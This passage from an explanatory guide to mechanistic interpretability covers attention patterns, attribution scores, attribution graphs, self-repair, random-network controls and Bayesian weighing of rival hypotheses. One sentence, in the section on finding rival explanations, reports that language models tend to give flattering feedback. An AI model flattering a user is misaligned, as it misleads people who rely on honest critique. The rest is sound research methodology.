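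Researchers also disagree about whether a sink holds information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one study that treats it as a null position and another that treats it as a staging area for information the model will collect later. In an ordinary language model, the first position can't store anything about the rest of the prompt because it never receives information from any other token, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains. But the amount of attention a head puts there can vary from prompt to prompt, and later parts of the model could use that variation. Sinks at later positions, such as punctuation marks, can store information about the tokens before them.

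Some newer designs let a head write nothing, which removes the need for a sink, and others add a built-in sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token can still draw substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a built-in sink.

### Positions are not words

The labels along the edges of the grid are words, but the head reads the residual stream at each position, which by the middle layers contains information from many other positions. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library for inspecting models, gives the example of the period at the end of a sentence. The residual stream there may hold a summary of the sentence, and a head that attends to the period may be collecting that summary.

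In the IOI prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the four heads that steer the name movers away from "John" attend from the last word to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They mainly pass on the position of the *first* "John", to which they barely attend, although the attention pattern suggests that they collect the word "John". Earlier heads have already brought the information about position to the second "John". When Wang and colleagues reversed only this information, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. Reversing only the information about the word lowered the difference to 1.77.

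A clear pattern can also have nothing to do with the output in question. An induction head responds to repetition. If "Harry Potter" occurred earlier and the current word is "Harry", the head attends to "Potter" and raises the logit for "Potter". The TransformerLens demo shows that many heads in GPT-2 small have the attention pattern of an induction head, but only a few of them matter for IOI.

### Is attention an explanation?

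In 2019 researchers disputed the more ambitious practice of using attention weights to highlight the words responsible for a model's prediction. Most of the models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, followed by a single attention layer that combined the results into a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They compared the weights with how sensitive the output was to each word, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. The average was about 0.44 for film reviews, but for posts about baseball and hockey it was 0.07 in one class and 0.21 in the other. Shuffling the weights often changed the prediction very little, even when one word had most of the attention.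 They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost the same prediction. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" left the output at 0.01.

In one exception, a model predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, and shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words were decisive.

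Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computes them and picked a new set for each text. An average film review has 179 words to weight and only one output to match, so it is not surprising that they found weights that matched it.

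Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests. They first forced the model to weight all words equally. On one news dataset, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, barely changed (0.964 to 0.960), so the model didn't need to weight words differently there, and results on that dataset couldn't settle the dispute. They then retrained the model from different random seeds to see how much the attention weights normally vary. The weights were fairly stable on film-review sentences but varied a lot on diabetes notes without a diagnosis.

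For the third test, they put the original weights into a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original ones. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words matter. Finally, they trained a complete model to make the same predictions with different attention. They managed this on all four datasets they tried, though the weights changed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. On the diabetes task, weights from a model trained this way helped the simpler model much less (0.503).

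The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that a model can often reach the same prediction with very different attention weights, so the weights do not identify a single set of words responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter deny that this makes the weights meaningless. They say that attention offers *an* explanation, which may be plausible without being faithful to how the model works.

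Both sets of results could arise if the recurrent network has already spread the verdict "negative" over many positions. In the formula, f(x_j) would then be similar at all of them, and any weights that add up to 1 would give nearly the same output. This would also explain why Jain and Wallace found much better agreement, 0.67 or more on the same two tasks, in a model that processes each word separately before attention.

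A transformer has many layers of attention, so a head's attention to a position is even weaker evidence that the word there caused the answer.

### From a pattern to a tested hypothesis

Mechanistic interpretability researchers usually use attention patterns more modestly, as a source of hypotheses about single heads. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the IOI name movers, is an example.

Wang and colleagues already knew from patching that this head and two others directly favoured the correct name. They then found that the heads' average attention weight from the final position to the correct name was 0.59. They guessed that the heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever name they attend to. The attention pattern supports only the first part of this guess, because a head with the same pattern might instead write a signal that some name comes next, or information about Mary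 that a later layer turns into her name.

To test the second part, Wang and colleagues first found in 500 sentences that the more a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). This could still be peculiar to IOI sentences in which the head attends to the right name anyway, so they also tested f directly. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head had given that name an attention weight of 1, and converted the result into logits. The same name was nearly always among the top five tokens for the name movers, but not for an average head.

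Heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer first, then head) show why this check was needed. They also attend to the correct name, but they lower its logit. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of what these heads write, the name's logit was among the top five 98% of the time. Someone who had only the attention patterns would have grouped these heads with the name movers.

The copying test doesn't explain why head 9.9 attends to "Mary" and not "John". In the TransformerLens demo, each pair of prompts has the same two names in the same places, but a different person gives. Copying only the head's attention pattern from one prompt to the other had a large effect on the answer, while copying only its value vectors, from which it computes f, had almost none. So the difference that affects the answer is in where the head attends, and its cause must be earlier in the model. Wang and colleagues traced it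 to the four steering heads. When they replaced the signal from those heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

Some striking patterns take longer to lead to a hypothesis. The parity heads in Othello-GPT made sense to Nanda only after he got the idea of ownership from a single neuron.

### Quick checks on a striking pattern

The easiest check is to plot the same head on other prompts. Reversing the order of the names takes seconds and distinguishes "attends to the name that occurs once" from "attends to the second name". Quite different kinds of text are also useful, because a head that seems to attend only to the first token may attend elsewhere when the text contains something the original prompts lack. When Wang and colleagues added a second mention of "Mary", the steering heads attended to that as well, a behaviour their analysis of the original sentences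 did not cover.

Random text has no grammar or meaning, so researchers can use it to test whether a head follows a simple rule. In the IOI circuit, two early heads attend from the second "John" to the word *after* the first "John", which looks odd for heads that help detect a repeated name. Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. A head that finds duplicates should attend 100 places back, to the earlier copy, while an induction head should attend 99 places back, to the token after it. The two early heads were among the five that most closely followed the induction rule.

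A head can fail this test and still be relevant. Head 0.10 did not stand out as a duplicate finder on random tokens, but on ordinary text it attended to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name. Random tokens contain few names, so they were a poor test for that head.

Another check is to multiply each weight by the length of f(x_j) and redraw the attention pattern. If a bright column fades, the head was probably using that position as a default that adds little to its output. If the column stays bright, the next question is what the vector contains. For a suspected copying head, the test that Wang and colleagues used takes little extra work.

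None of these checks shows that the head matters for the behaviour under study. Showing that requires patching or ablation, and backup heads can make the results misleading. In the TransformerLens demo, head 9.9 directly contributed 2.99 of an average logit difference of 3.55, so removing its output at the final position should have left about 0.57. The difference fell only to 2.92 because other heads changed their outputs. This is why it helps to measure what a head itself writes before deciding that its pattern is irrelevant.

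## Reading attribution scores and top examples

The 2.99 for what head 9.9 itself writes is an attribution score, an estimate of how much one part of a model contributed to an output. Researchers compute these scores in several ways, and the same part can score high with one method and near zero with another.

### Direct logit attribution

To get the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream at the last position by a scale factor S, which keeps the numbers in a standard range, and compares the result with one learned vector per token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate each part's share of a logit separately. If w_Mary is the vector for "Mary", then

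direct effect of a part = (what the part wrote · w_Mary) ÷ S

and the direct effects of all the parts add up to the logit, apart from a constant. To study the choice between two names, a researcher uses w_Mary − w_John instead. One run of the model gives a score for every part, which is why Nanda could begin the Othello project this way.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) explains that, in causal terms, this score is the change in the output when one part is removed and all the others are held fixed. It therefore leaves out any effect a part has through later parts. In the IOI task, the heads that steer the name movers towards "Mary" work almost entirely by changing where other heads attend. Only what a part writes at the last position can have a direct effect, because an attention head has to carry forward anything written earlier in the sentence. What the early heads write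 at the second "John" therefore scores exactly zero, however much the answer depends on it.

Direct logit attribution can also overstate a component's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes an early component that adds x to a logit and a later component that adds −0.7x in response. The early component gets a score of x, but its net effect is 0.3x.

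### Attribution patching

Activation patching does measure effects through later parts, but each patch needs its own run of the model. For the half a million neuron activations that GPT-2 small computes on a 14-token sentence, that means half a million runs. Attribution patching estimates all of them from one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to find how much a tiny change in each internal number would change the output. That rate of change is the gradient, and

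estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient at the old activation

The estimate assumes that the metric's slope stays the same from the old value to the new one. Suppose the metric is max(0, a − 1), which is zero until a exceeds 1 and then rises one for one. If a is 0 in the original run and 3 in the other run, a real patch would raise the metric from 0 to 2. But the gradient at a = 0 is 0, so the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0. For a patch in the opposite direction, from 3 to 0, the estimate is −3 × 1 = −3, while the true effect is −2.

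Transformers have many such bends. Many neurons are almost inactive until their input passes a threshold, and when a head already gives one position nearly all its attention, a small change in the scores barely changes the attention weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which relies on gradient scores, acknowledges that they can misjudge the size of an influence. One remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two values. In the example, the slope is 0 for the first third of the interval and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct. This takes a few more passes through the model.

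Attribution patching is most useful for making a shortlist, which a researcher then checks with real patches. Checking only the high-scoring parts will expose overestimates, but it won't find parts whose scores were wrongly zero. Patching a random sample of the low-scoring parts as well gives some idea of how many important parts the shortlist has missed.

### Attribution graphs

Both methods score parts the researcher has already chosen, such as heads or neurons, which may not correspond to anything a person can name. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a substitute for part of the model from more readable pieces and traces influence through that substitute.

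The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a very large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time, but it is trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial cases.

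Half is not good enough to explain a particular answer, so researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's output, they add the difference back as an *error node*. They also fix the attention patterns and scale factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that it works the same way, because the error nodes would make up the difference even for a very bad transcoder. The match also holds only for that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

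With attention and scaling fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution from node s to node t is

edge from s to t = activation of s × connection weight from s to t

An attribution graph is the network of these edges, from the words of the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software removes the ones with little influence on the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes by about a factor of ten and reduce the explained share of behaviour by about 20%.

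*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features found using a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

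This experiment is much better evidence than the graph, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls a hypothesis on its own. The paper notes that the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, so a replacement that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that did not appear. However, Lindsey and colleagues explain that the way they intervene guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

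#### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is hard to quantify, and "satisfying" is their own judgement. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Someone who makes a graph for a new prompt will therefore probably learn little from it.

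Sometimes error nodes prevent researchers from tracing a behavior to its source. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no inputs in the graph, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back any further.

In other cases the important step is in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to that token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

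Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs' influence scores predict effects in the original model. They suppressed one feature, measured the effect on another, and compared the results with the scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the scores are a good guide to which experiments are worth running. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement model and the original pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, making the predictions worse.

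A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can trace how a model adds 57 and 39 but can't directly show how it adds any two numbers. In a joint report by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where this matters. Other work had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition contain what look like entries in a lookup table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The joint report suggests that transcoders can break up geometric structure of this kind, because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry.

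#### Follow-up work in 2026

Researchers have since made the replacement models somewhat better. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on 100 prompts. The best had a replacement score of 0.617, meaning that the graph traced about 62% of the influence on the output all the way back to the words of the prompt. The other 38% began at error nodes. The same design scored 0.902 on completeness, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for each step whose inputs are features or words. Reporting only completeness can therefore hide how much of the influence has no known origin.

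The part of a circuit that people read may explain little of the model's behavior. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes earlier work on circuits of sparse features in which the circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the features people could read depended on error nodes they could not.

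Other groups have applied the method to models that process or generate images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that takes both images and text, though human experts still had to derive the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* draws graphs from a different breakdown of the model, based on its weights. It acknowledges that these graphs record how strongly one node influenced another on a given input, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

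### Self-repair

The obvious way to check any of these scores is to remove the part and measure what happens. The result can be misleading, though, because later parts sometimes compensate for the removed one, as the backup heads in IOI do. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its direct effect and may also damage later layers that rely on it.

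To find out why, they compared every later layer's direct effect before and after the removal. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 increase the answer's logit more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that raised it was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the direct effect removed and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

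Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and Nanda suggested the same for Othello-GPT. But dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model, which DeepMind trained without dropout, also shows backup behavior.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same thing in single heads on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

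If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Across a million tokens of text, Pythia-1B, an openly available model, on average partly compensated for the removal of many of its heads, and other model families showed the same pattern. The amount of self-repair varied a lot between tokens. For the same head, the model might compensate for very little of the loss on one token and overcompensate on the next, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

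#### Where the repair comes from

"Repair" suggests that the model has a mechanism for coping with damage, but some of it is a side effect of arithmetic. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the scale factor S gets smaller, and dividing by a smaller number makes every other contribution bigger. If S′ is the scale factor after the removal and no other part changes,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

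If a token has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on it, and ablating the head shrinks the scale factor enough that S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's effect seems to have been repaired, though no other part of the model behaves differently.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. How much rescaling matters depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the scale factor shrank 91% of the time when they swapped in the head's output from unrelated text, 99% of the time when they used its average output, and every time when they set the output to zero.

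A part's attribution score can also differ from the effect of removing it when a second part cancels some of its output. Suppose the first part adds x to a logit and the second responds by adding −0.7x. If a researcher removes the first, the second has nothing left to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons in the last MLP layer often act like the second part, though the neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

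They also propose, more speculatively, that several heads can do the same job and that the first to do it signals to the others that the job is done. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small fit this idea. On ordinary text, they sometimes copy names even when the main name movers are intact. They also start copying names when given the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. But the idea doesn't fit every head, since induction heads, for instance, do not seem to be repaired.

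#### What a small ablation effect means

A head can have a large direct effect on an output even when removing it changes nothing. Rushing and Nanda say that the "true effect" becomes unclear in such cases. Whether the head was important depends on the researcher's question, because the head contributed to the output but the model could also have produced it without the head. The head is part of the explanation of how the model produced its answer, but removing it won't stop the behaviour.

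This problem has a limited effect on finding circuits. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few parts tend to matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones generally still stand out. Errors are more likely among borderline parts, especially if the model compensates for some much more than for others.

Researchers can easily spot possible repair by comparing a part's direct effect with its ablation effect. If the direct effect is large and the ablation effect is small, they can look for later parts whose contributions changed and remove them together with the original part. Keeping the scale factor fixed during the ablation eliminates the arithmetic side effect. If both effects are small, repair is still possible, because a part that acts only through later parts may also have a substitute. Neither study measured that kind of repair.

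### A neuron's strongest examples

An attribution score can identify a neuron or feature as important without showing what it responds to. Researchers usually then run a lot of text through the model and read the passages where the neuron or feature is most active. Nanda did the same with 30 Othello positions and arrived at the right hypothesis, but this method can also suggest a convincing wrong one.

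In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT seemed to share one clear meaning when they came from one dataset and a different clear meaning when they came from another. They called this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose a neuron's activation goes up by 4 when a passage mentions a river and by 3 when it contains a date. In a collection of travel writing, the 20 strongest examples will probably all mention rivers. In a collection of contracts, which rarely mention rivers, they will all contain dates. A researcher who studies only one of these collections could describe the examples correctly and still have the wrong account of the neuron. Reading another 20 top examples from the same collection wouldn't help.

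Even within one dataset, the top examples are a tiny and unusual sample. A neuron that is active on 1% of a million tokens is active 10,000 times, and the 20 strongest cases are 0.2% of those. A researcher can get a more representative sample by dividing the range of activations into bands, from the strongest down to zero, and reading randomly chosen examples from each. Ameisen and colleagues' displays include examples at levels between the maximum and zero for each feature. If the top examples mention rivers but those halfway down mention dates, the label "rivers" is wrong or incomplete. The researcher can also test the label on random passages that mention rivers, since the neuron should be active on them. Using more than one dataset guards against the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found.

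Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting when each feature was active. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For example, they had labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it was for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only "the sum ends in 5" fits 37 + 58. The researchers expect labels to be much less reliable for vaguer subjects such as refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

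A correct description of when a feature is active may still not reveal what it does. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), two of the features active when a model is asked for the colour of grass have similar top examples, all about green. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second does nothing. The second feature mostly feeds into features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and suppressing it changes the answer when the question is about the code for green.

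The Anthropic researchers assembled ten groups of three to five such lookalikes, with one feature in each group that affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. They scored its rankings from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1 (always last), so guessing would average 0.5. With top examples alone, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the output tokens each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. There were few groups, and the researchers had chosen features that look alike, so top examples are probably more informative in general than 0.457 suggests. But lookalikes are common enough that a label based on top examples isn't sufficient to identify which feature caused an answer.

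### Networks with nothing to find

A researcher can check one label by reading more examples. One way to check a whole method is to apply it to a network that cannot contain what the method is supposed to find. If the results look just as good there, then good-looking results on other networks are not evidence that the method has found it.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. These maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the network's classification of an image. The researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and regenerated the maps. With some methods the maps lost their structure, as they should. With others, such as guided backpropagation, they still traced the outline of the object, even though the network could no longer recognise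 anything. An edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network, can produce similar pictures. People had found these maps convincing because they could recognise the object in them, but its outline can come from the image alone.

#### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained the autoencoders on activations from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from several altered versions of each model. One version had random values for all its weights, matched to the trained weights in mean and variance. Another kept the learned word vectors and randomised everything else. A third was the model before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with each word's vector replaced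 by fresh noise every time the word occurred, which should leave nothing to interpret.

They scored the features with a standard automated procedure. A large language model reads examples and writes an explanation of the feature. It then uses the explanation to judge whether the words marked in a text are the ones where the feature was active. In the larger models, features from random transformers scored about as well as those from trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, features from random transformers scored noticeably worse.

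Many of the randomised models' features were active on just one word or a few, so "active on this word" was an accurate explanation and scored well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as it should if those features represent something more abstract than single words, but it did not increase in the randomised models. The standard score measures whether someone can describe a feature, so a feature can score well even if the model did not learn it.

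#### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions in its brain using an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis tested many locations without allowing for how many would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem and proposes a statistical test.

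The test takes whatever score the researcher would report, such as a probe's accuracy, and repeats the whole analysis on B randomised versions of the network. Then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. With 100, a result passes if at most four of them match it.

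The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 randomised networks for each. The first predicts whether a film review is positive or negative from BERT's activations, using 1,000 sentences. It did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test found no significant difference between it and probes on randomised BERTs at any layer. The later layers came closer to a significant difference. The second predicts parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and did significantly better than on random networks only in BERT's middle layers.

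The third looks for a "world model" in Pythia-160M by predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions of the model kept the learned word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers slightly improved it. By the last layers, the difference between the trained and random networks was large compared with the variation among the random ones. So the trained layers add some information about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would imply.

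#### Random networks are not empty

The salmon comparison is unfair to random networks in one respect, because a random transformer does process text, whereas a dead fish doesn't process photographs. The transformer's layers scramble the word vectors without destroying them, so different words still produce different activations. A probe can detect "awful" and "wonderful" in those activations and classify film reviews well. Heap and colleagues raise this point themselves. A random network performs a simple computation that preserves or even amplifies the structure of its input, and a sparse autoencoder may be describing that computation correctly.

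*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar qualification about parts of speech. The layers that failed the test do contain part-of-speech information, but the test measures only what training added. This is also why the type of text matters. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. In a list of chess moves, a useful idea such as a fork doesn't correspond to any one word, so a random network has much less to pass on.

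Each random control is therefore useful only for a particular question. Randomising all the weights tests whether the result depends on training at all. Keeping the word vectors and randomising the layers tests whether the layers add anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe would find a pattern even in arbitrary labels. The film-review experiment is consistent with the claim that BERT's activations contain information about sentiment, but it doesn't support the claim that BERT's layers work out the sentiment of a review.

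Passing the test is also weak evidence for an explanation, as the paper acknowledges, because several incompatible explanations may pass it. Its example is a tiny network in which two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Adding more random networks won't help to choose between them. The researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The real output becomes 1, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the circuit with both parts. In a large network with self-repair, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

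The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements because exploratory work is meant to generate hypotheses. A researcher browsing top examples for ideas doesn't need 100 random networks. But some controls take so little effort that they are worth running early. Shuffling a probe's labels, for example, requires no new runs of the model and can save days of work on a spurious pattern.

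## Weighing rival explanations and discarding them

A result can pass every control and still fit more than one hypothesis. For example, the name movers' attention to "Mary" is expected whether they copy names or only signal that a name comes next. Nanda recommends asking whether an observation was more likely under hypothesis A or hypothesis B, not only whether one's favourite hypothesis predicted it.

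Probability theory makes this precise. The likelihood of an observation under a hypothesis is the chance of seeing that observation if the hypothesis is true. Then

odds of A to B afterwards = odds of A to B before × (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B)

If the attention pattern has a likelihood of 0.9 under both hypothesis A and hypothesis B, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An observation can also favour a hypothesis under which it was unlikely. If its likelihood is 0.3 under A and 0.03 under B, it multiplies the odds of A over B by ten.

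Nanda thinks it is generally overkill to put explicit numbers on everything. In most projects the numbers would be guesses, and most of the benefit comes from having to think about B at all.

Likelihood ratios for several observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis, which is easy to overlook. Three independent observations that each favour hypothesis A by 4 to 1 together favour it by 64 to 1. But if the observations are three attention plots from nearly identical sentences, the second and third would have looked like the first under either hypothesis, so the total is still about 4 to 1.

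The other condition is that A and B can't both be true. In the IOI work, "the heads pass on which word occurred twice" and "the heads pass on where it first occurred" looked like rivals, but both were right. A safer list of hypotheses would have been "only the word", "only the position" and "both".

### The explanation nobody has thought of

Comparing two hypotheses shows which one fits the evidence better, but both may be wrong. Nanda warns that the standard picture of hypothesis testing assumes a complete list of hypotheses, and that most of the probability should normally be on "something I haven't thought of yet", which philosophers call the catch-all.

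Suppose a researcher gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.2 and the catch-all 0.5, and then makes an observation with a likelihood of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. The odds of A to B rise from 1.5 to 6, whatever the catch-all does. But the probability of A is now

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × c)

where c is the likelihood of the observation under the catch-all.

| | Before | After, if c = 0.1 | After, if c = 0.8 |
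| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Catch-all | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

A ends up more likely than not only if c is below 0.4. In the last column, the observation nearly eliminates B but barely raises the probability of A, because the catch-all explains the observation just as well.

Nobody knows c, because it depends on explanations that nobody has stated. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony argued in *Scientific Inference* (1970) for reserving some probability for a catch-all, so that scientists stay open to theories not yet proposed. Wesley Salmon replied in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990) that estimating the catch-all's likelihood would mean predicting the future course of science, and recommended comparing only the theories already proposed. That comparison still gives the 6 to 1, but it can't show whether A is probably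 true.

Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues from history that the catch-all, the possibility that the true explanation is one nobody has considered, deserves a lot of weight. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each had a theory of inheritance, and each failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time and that later biologists took seriously. If scientists regularly miss good alternatives, eliminating every rival they can think of gives only weak support to the explanation that remains.

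Stanford's examples are grand theories about things nobody could observe at the time. "This head copies names" is a much narrower claim, and a researcher can rerun the model as often as they like, so the catch-all probably deserves less weight for such a claim. Nanda's "most" is also advice for exploration, when a researcher has only a few hunches, and applying it unchanged after a year of careful tests would be odd.

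Experiments can also help estimate c. The random-network controls described earlier measure how often a result turns up without the proposed mechanism, and c is high if it does so often. Vague results such as "removing this layer hurts performance" have a high c almost by definition, while c is low for a detailed prediction, such as Nanda's prediction that a linear probe could read ownership across the Othello board.

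Researchers can take the catch-all seriously and still back a hypothesis. Nanda thinks it is a mistake to be so sceptical that one never works out the implications of a promising but unproven idea, because good experiments come from those implications.

### Where rivals come from

It makes sense to test the dull explanations first, because most of them take less time to check than the exciting hypothesis. Nanda says that one of the most common reasons for dismissing a paper is a simple, boring explanation of the results that its authors never tested, and estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because of too little scepticism. In interpretability, the list of dull explanations is fairly short: the component being studied may do something the model needs for any text, the probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model, the prompt may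 be unclear, or the code may have a bug.

To find less obvious rivals, Nanda suggests setting a five-minute timer and listing ways the hypothesis could be false, or writing out the best case for it and looking for the step that feels weak. Other researchers, especially mentors, often see alternatives that the person closest to the project has missed. Language models are a quick substitute, but their feedback tends to be flattering, so Nanda recommends presenting the argument as someone else's.

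The next step is to write down what each rival explanation predicts for each possible experiment. An experiment whose expected result has a likelihood of 0.95 under A and 0.9 under B is hardly worth running, because that result would barely favor A over B. The researcher should also ask what result would make them drop A. If they would put any failure down to a bug, the experiment can only support A, and they should fix that before running it.

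Discarding explanation B means spending no more time on it, which is a weaker claim than saying it is false. How strong the evidence against B has to be depends on how long the next test would take. At 20 to 1 against B, a two-week experiment is probably not worth running, but a five-minute one may be. It helps to record which result led to the decision, because B should be reconsidered if that result turns out to be faulty.

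### Tests that expect a yes

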